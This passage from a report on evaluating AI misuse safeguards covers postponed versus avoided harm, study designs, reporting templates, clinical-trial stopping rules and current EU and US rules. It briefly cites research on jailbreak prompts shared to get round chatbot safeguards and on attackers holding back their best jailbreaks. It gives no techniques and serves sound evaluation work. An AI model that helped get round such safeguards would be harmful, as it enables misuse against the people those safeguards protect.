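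A public database covers more than one provider, but estimates based on it can still be wrong if it covers some providers better than others. Suppose it includes half of the scams involving the well-known provider and a tenth of those involving less prominent ones. When scams move from the well-known provider to the others, the recorded total falls from 500 to 340. This looks like a 32% reduction in harm, even though total harm hasn't changed.

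Providers could pool their data, as some already do when they ban a scam network. But Gomez and colleagues describe a set of influence campaigns, linked to Russian military intelligence, that even complete sharing would not have revealed. Investigators connected the campaigns through national intelligence work, journalism and media audits.

Counting harm from the victims' side is therefore safer. A bank can add up its customers' losses to scams without knowing which model the scammers used. It can also include scams that involved no AI, in case criminals went back to writing their own messages. But a safeguard affecting 5% of all scams would be hard to detect in the total.

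Records can also show little harm because attackers are waiting. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues from a simple theoretical model, not observed behaviour, that some attackers may hold back their best jailbreaks until AI models are more capable. This would make current safeguards look stronger than they are.

### Designs that separate postponed from avoided harm

Many evaluations compare harm shortly before a measure with harm shortly after it. Abraham and colleagues did this for 22 laws, company policies and other steps against deepfakes, comparing the three months before each one with the three months after. They found a large fall after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. But the database was then gaining only about one deepfake incident every three or four months, so the result depends on very few events. Three months is also shorter than the current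 open-weight lag, so such a comparison would miss harm that a safeguard postponed until the next open-weight release.

**Staggered introduction** gives a measure to some groups earlier than others. Anthropic's free scans of open-source software would suit this design. If more projects applied than the company could scan at once, it could scan them in random order and compare attacks on scanned projects with attacks on those still waiting. Anything else that changed during the year, such as a new open-weight model, would affect both groups.

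The evaluator has to control the start dates, and the later group has to wait long enough. If measure A started in one group at month 0, the gap between the groups would start to shrink only at month 27 and would close at about month 50. Few officials would leave a group unprotected for that long. If the later group gets the measure sooner, the evaluator may compare newly protected people with people already in a rebound, which makes the measure look better than it is.

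The design also fails when attackers can move between groups. If only one of a scammer's two accounts has the new filter, the scammer will use the other. Staggering therefore works better for defences attached to particular targets, though attackers may still switch to unprotected ones.

**Comparison groups with different exposure** are useful when a measure starts everywhere at once, as the car subsidy did. Suppose attackers use the restricted model in 60% of attacks on one industry and 10% of attacks on another. If the restriction stops half of the attacks that use the model, total attacks fall by 30% in the first industry and 5% in the second. The evaluator divides the 25-point difference between these declines by the 50-point difference in exposure and correctly concludes that the restriction stopped half of the attacks that used the model.

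The evaluator then keeps following both industries after attackers get a substitute, to see whether the gap between their cumulative totals closes.

This requires a measure of exposure from before the restriction and evidence that the two industries would otherwise have followed similar trends. The estimate can also be far off if attackers switch targets. Suppose 100 of the 300 attacks that the first industry escaped hit the second industry instead. The second industry's total then rises by 5%, and the same calculation gives an estimate that the restriction stopped 70% of the attacks that used the model. The restriction actually stopped 250 of 700, or 36%.

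With **follow-up after the measure ends**, the evaluator checks directly for a rebound by continuing to count harm after a developer lifts a restriction or a substitute makes it irrelevant. If harm returns to the baseline without rising above it, the measure probably prevented harm in the earlier period rather than delaying it.

This takes unchanged definitions, a baseline that is still accurate and a budget that outlasts the measure. A slow rebound is the hardest to detect. Suppose 300 postponed incidents return over five years, adding five a month to a baseline of 100. Monthly counts vary randomly by about ten incidents, so no single month would look unusual. Over the five years, the extra 300 would be almost four times the random variation in the total. But if the evaluator overestimated the baseline by just 5%, the results would not show the rebound.

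**Projection from a model** is the only one of these designs that can give an answer before the postponed harm arrives. If harm doubles every D months, a restriction delays attackers by d months and the reduction at the snapshot is R, extending the earlier formula for a pure delay gives the share of harm that never returns:

s = 1 − (1 − R) × 2^(d/D)

With an apparent reduction of 50% and a doubling time of six months, the lasting share depends on the delay as follows.

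| Delay | Share of harm avoided |
|---|---:|
| 4 months | 21% |
| 5 months | 11% |
| 6 months | 0% |
| 7 months | −12% |

A one-month error in the delay changes the answer by about ten percentage points, and with a delay of seven months the restriction would have increased total harm. The separate estimate of the delay, such as one from AISI's tests, therefore has to be accurate. The formula also stops working once growth slows.

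A projection can fail because it only extends an old trend. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) studied prompts that people had shared online for getting round AI models' safeguards. The number of shared prompts fell after OpenAI made ChatGPT more resistant to them in June 2023. Cebrian and colleagues compared the fall with a projection of the earlier growth and concluded that the update had made a tangible difference. But their data end six months after the update and can't show whether people gave up, moved to other models or stopped sharing their methods.

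The choice of model affects the forecast even without a new safeguard. Abraham and colleagues forecast deepfake incidents for the following year with three standard methods, which gave 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 a month. The average is 9.3, but using it alone as a baseline would hide the disagreement. If six incidents a month followed the introduction of a measure, it would seem to have prevented almost two-thirds of the harm compared with the highest forecast, and to have more than doubled the harm compared with the lowest.

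## Writing the evaluation report

When forecasts disagree as widely as the three for deepfakes did, an evaluator may be tempted to publish only the harm so far, which is easier to defend than a projected final total with a wide range. Readers will then judge the measure by harm so far alone. A standard list of contents for the report makes the projection harder to leave out.

### What to include

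An evaluation report should open with the safety measure and the baseline it is compared against. Developers often change their safeguards, so the report should say when the measure was in place and which users it applied to. It should also state the baseline explicitly, because a reader may assume that the comparison is with a world without the AI model when it is with the same model without safeguards.

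The report should then state the harm counted, the records used and any correction for late reporting. A provider that banned fewer accounts and a bank whose customers lost less money could both write that "misuse fell by 40%", but only the bank would be measuring harm.

The report should state the date or event that ends the horizon, why the evaluator chose it, and when. Readers can then check whether the period is long enough for every measure compared, and whether the evaluator had already seen results when choosing it.

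The interim result is the harm up to a stated date. That date belongs in the same sentence as the number, because journalists and officials will quote the sentence without the rest of the report.

The report then gives the final total with a range, and labels the total as observed or projected. The range has to cover uncertainty about how long the measure holds attackers back, as well as chance variation in the counts.

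The evaluator should also say how much of the reduction in harm at the interim date is harm postponed and how much is harm avoided. Readers can't always work this out by subtracting one total from the other, because a measure may keep avoiding harm after the interim date.

If the projection relies on defenders using the time well, the report should say who will do what, and by when. Commey suggests tying early access for defenders to milestones such as tested patches, protected assets and support for organisations that could not otherwise install fixes. The report should also include evidence of results as well as activity. For example, in July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to check AI-assisted reports of software flaws and pass them to defenders of government systems and critical infrastructure. The White House said intake had begun but, as Commey notes,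 gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

Finally, the report should list the events that would reopen the evaluation. Naming them in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away.

### A specimen at month 24

The following sample uses measures A and B from the invented example. In it, A is an access restriction and B is a patching programme.

| Item | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
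| Measure | Access restriction, in force since month 0 | Patching programme, running since month 0 |
| Baseline | Model on general release, no extra patching | Same |
| Harm counted | Confirmed incidents from all AI models, corrected for late reports | Same |
| Horizon | Month 50, chosen before any results: 99% of baseline incidents by month 44, plus a six-month delay | Month 50, to match A |
| Interim result at month 24 | 200 incidents against 500 under the baseline, 60% fewer | 350 against 500, 30% fewer |
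| Final total (projected) | 1,000 incidents, 0% fewer than the baseline (range: 22% fewer to 28% more) | 700 incidents, 30% fewer (range: 20% to 39% fewer) |
| Incidents missing at month 24 | 300 postponed, 0 avoided | 0 postponed, 150 avoided |
| Defenders' use of the time | No improvement assumed | Vendors keep the fixes in later versions |
| Reopen if | New incidents in months 24 to 30 fall outside 265 to 335 | New incidents in months 24 to 30 fall outside 180 to 240 |

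A's range reflects both chance variation and uncertainty about the delay. If the delay were five months instead of six, A's 200 incidents should be compared with the baseline's count five months earlier, which was 240, and A would have permanently prevented about 16% of the harm. If the delay were seven months, the baseline's count seven months earlier was only 166, and A would be on course for 21% more harm than the baseline. We can't tell from the early record which delay is right, because all three imply 15 or 16 incidents by month 12.

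Counting new incidents over the next six months will help, because a delay of five months implies about 265, six months implies 300, and seven months implies 335. These are the limits in the last row of A's column.

B's range accounts only for chance variation, because the evaluator assumed that the patches keep working. If B only delayed harm by 2.7 months, it would have produced the same 30% reduction at month 24, but there would be about 333 new incidents by month 30, compared with 210 if B prevents harm. That is so far above B's upper limit of 240 that the evaluator would have to withdraw the projection.

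A's entry changes if defences improve during the delay. In the following figures, the delay is still six months, and each month of delay reduces the harm still to come by a fixed share.

| Monthly improvement | Reduction at month 24 | Missing incidents postponed | Missing incidents avoided | Final reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 60% | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 65% | 266 | 57 | 11% |
| 5.8% | 72% | 210 | 150 | 30% |

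At 5.8% a month, A matches B's final total. At that rate, A has 360 fewer incidents than the baseline at month 24 and 300 fewer at the end. A had postponed 210 incidents by month 24, but subtracting 300 from 360 gives only 60, because A avoids another 150 after that month.

The evaluator must check a more favourable row against the record before copying it into the specimen. A has had 200 incidents, but an improvement of 5.8% a month with a six-month delay would have produced only 140. At that rate of improvement, the delay would have to be about four and a half months to fit 200 incidents, which gives a final reduction of 23%.

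### Wording

Most misleading statements about A come from using a word that describes the final total for a result at month 24.

| Month-24 data support this | They do not support this |
|---|---|
| "There were 60% fewer incidents by month 24 than we estimate there would have been without A." | "A prevented 60% of incidents." |
| "A had the fewest incidents by month 24." | "A is the most effective measure." |
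| "By month 24, A's reduction was twice as large as B's." | "A works twice as well as B." |
| "We had seen no rebound by month 24." | "The attacks are not coming back." |

"Prevented", "averted", "stopped" and "saved" all imply that the harm will never occur. "Cut" and "reduced" are ambiguous, so they need a date. The statement about A's rebound, which begins at month 27, shows why the date matters even when the news is good.

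The interim result alone doesn't support "B prevented 30% of incidents" either, although that claim turns out to be true in this example. The evaluator can instead write, "We project that B will prevent 30% of incidents by month 50, with a range of 20% to 39%, if the patches stay in place." An accurate headline for A would be "Access restriction delays attacks by about six months".

### When nobody can estimate the final total

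Sometimes the evaluator has no useful estimate of how long a delay will last. The entry for the final total should then read "not estimated", with a statement such as this one:

> By [date], [number] incidents had occurred under [measure], compared with an estimated [number] under [baseline]. We cannot estimate the final total because [reason]. If all the incidents avoided by that date occur later, the measure will have prevented none. If none of them occur and the measure has no further effect, it will have prevented [number]. It would prevent more harm than [alternative] only if [condition]. We will report again by [date], or within [period] of [event].

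For A, the two scenarios give 0 and 300 incidents prevented. These are not firm limits, because a measure can keep preventing harm, and postponed harm can be worse when it arrives, as it was in Indonesia. The most useful part of the report is often the condition under which one measure beats the other. Here, A would beat B only if it permanently prevented more than 300 incidents, and an official may be able to judge whether that is plausible without a precise forecast. The evaluator should not rank the measures before that judgment has been made.

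### How clinical trials keep interim and final results apart

Medical researchers have long had to decide what to do when an early result looks very good. They call a look at the data before a trial's planned end an interim analysis, and normally schedule it in advance. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test it at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% threshold each time, they have about a 14% chance of at least one apparently significant result. Rules for stopping a trial early therefore usually require stronger evidence at an early look than a single final test would.

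Recent international guidance also requires planning. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft from the body through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. It covers trials that allow "pre-specified modifications" based on an interim analysis, according to EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that companies praised the draft overall but objected that justifying an adaptive design would take more work than justifying an ordinary one.

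An independent data monitoring committee is preferably involved in the decision to stop a trial. According to *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, the main reasons for stopping are to avoid denying patients a beneficial treatment and to make the result known quickly. The committee has to weigh these benefits against the risk of publishing an exaggerated effect or missing side effects that appear late. An earlier review by the same research group found that trials stopped early for benefit were becoming more common and that their reports often left out relevant information about the decision.

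Early stopping exaggerates benefits because researchers are more likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look good. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* describes this as stopping at a "random high". We would expect later trials of the same treatment to find a smaller effect.

For example, suppose a safeguard reduces incidents by 20%. At the interim analysis, the unprotected group has 100 incidents on average and the protected group has 80. The evaluators will stop and announce success if the protected group has at least 34 fewer incidents. About one trial in six would meet that condition by chance. Even if those trials followed the stopping rule exactly, they would report an average reduction of about 36%, nearly twice the true effect.

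Reviews of real trials fit this explanation. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* describes Montori and colleagues' review of 143 trials that stopped early for benefit. On average, they had recruited 63% of the planned patients, and the median reduction in risk was 47%. Trials with fewer events reported larger effects. This doesn't prove that any particular trial was wrong, since trials of very effective treatments are also more likely to stop early.

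Simulation can separate the two explanations because the researchers set the true effect. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials, selected those that met the stopping criteria and compared their apparent benefit with the true benefit. An evaluator could test a stopping rule for an AI safeguard this way before using it.

A larger trial reduces the problem of random highs but, as measure A showed, it would not correct the horizon error.

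Stopping early can also remove the comparison group that would have revealed the mistake. If officials try A in half the country and extend it to the other half at month 24 because of the good result, they will have no group without A left to compare against when A's rebound arrives. Evaluators should keep tracking outcomes after they report, as researchers can keep following patients after a trial's results are reported, and they should keep a comparison group for as long as they reasonably can. If the developer has an interest in the result, someone else should decide when the evaluation ends.

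### What current AI rules require

The EU's code and the US government's draft guidance each include parts of this template. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, comes close on baselines, because developers who sign the code must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities. They must also write something much like a list of reopening events, stating the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which their case for accepting the risk "would no longer hold", and update their report if one of those conditions occurs.

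The code sets several time periods, but they serve other purposes.

| Period in the code | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| 2 to 15 days | First report on a serious incident, depending on the type of harm |
| 60 days after resolution | Final report on that incident |
| 6 months | Longest gap between report updates for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
| 12 months | Longest gap between reviews of the developer's safety framework, and how far ahead the review looks |
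| 5 years | Minimum time for keeping incident records |

None of the chapter's ten commitments sets a period over which developers must count a safeguard's effects. Developers must estimate "the probability and severity of harm", and may do so, for example, as a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. This example doesn't specify a period, although a 10% chance of €1 million in damage over a month is a very different risk from the same chance over ten years.

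The omission makes sense because the code is for judging whether the risks from a developer's own model are acceptable, so harm that moves to another company's model doesn't count against the developer. One provision does allow for restrictions losing their purpose, by exempting developers from the code's security requirements for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

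*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, draft guidance published in January 2025 by the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), advises developers to "account for alternative tools already available to threat actors" and to estimate how much risk their model adds. It also recommends assessing the risk that remains after safeguards and leaving a margin of safety, because attackers may keep learning how to get round the safeguards. Its recommended practices give no time period for these estimates.

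However, unlike the EU's commitments, the draft suggests documenting "a comparison between past risk assessment predictions and actual model impact" for similar models already in use. For safeguards, this would mean checking old projections of final totals against what happened. More guidance may follow, as NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses SI for "super intelligence", lists updated incident-response guidelines and better information sharing as future work.

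Developers' publications can also supply parts of an evaluation. System cards from Anthropic and OpenAI and model cards from Google DeepMind describe a model and its safety testing around the time of release. If testers found that a safeguard blocked 99% of harmful requests, that would describe the safeguard on the day of the test, but not how soon the people it blocked could get help elsewhere.

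The period covered by Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows when the company acted, but not how long the people behind the operations stayed away. Developers could follow up on banned groups after six and twelve months and publish the results in these reports.

Clymer and colleagues go further than the rules by justifying the one-month horizon in their example safety case as the time the developer would need to respond. They call the figure of one month arbitrary and expect real developers to substitute their own response time. This is a good model for justifying a horizon, although judging a delay requires a longer horizon.

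Commey's advice to name the decision horizon and define what would reopen the decision is part of a proposed memorandum for anyone deciding whether to release a model. The memorandum would also list the affected groups and estimate each group's chance of getting access with and without the release. For each group, it would include evidence on how well the group could turn access into attacks or protection. The memorandum is designed for release decisions rather than evaluations of harm, but an evaluator could copy most of it. Listing groups separately would be especially useful for A, because a single average delay can hide that some attackers waited a week and others two years.

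Ongoing harm needs a different trigger for review. Gomez and colleagues point out that rules in the EU and California mostly require a report only after a distinct event, and usually only after confirmed harm. For ongoing harm, they propose setting a tolerance in advance and responding to abnormal changes in its rate, severity or distribution, much as banks monitor fraud losses. The specimen's limits on new incidents work this way. They would detect a rebound made up of thousands of small frauds, even if none was serious enough to report alone.

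### A reader's checklist

A reader can often spot a misleading snapshot without access to the underlying data.

1. Find the last date covered by the headline number. If the report gives no date, treat the number as an interim result.
2. Check whether harm was still occurring at a high rate on that date. If so, the gap between the measure and the baseline has probably not settled.
3. Ask what the measure took away from attackers and when they could replace it. Data that end before a substitute appears can't show a rebound.
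4. Work out what delay would produce the same result. While harm is growing steadily, for example, a delay of one doubling time looks like a 50% reduction. If a delay that long is plausible, the number is weak evidence of prevention.
5. Look for results at other dates. A percentage that shrinks over time suggests a delay, but a steady one doesn't rule it out while harm is still growing.
6. Find out who chose the end date, and whether they had seen the results.
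7. Check whether the count includes harm from other AI models and other providers.
8. See what the margin of error covers. If it covers only chance, it doesn't show how uncertain the final total is.
9. Replace "prevented" with "had not yet occurred by" and the date. If the recommendation no longer seems to follow, it depended on an unstated forecast.
10. Look for a projected final total, and check whether the ranking stays the same across its range.
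11. Look for the date of the next report and the events that would bring it forward. If there are none, the interim result may be the last one anybody publishes.
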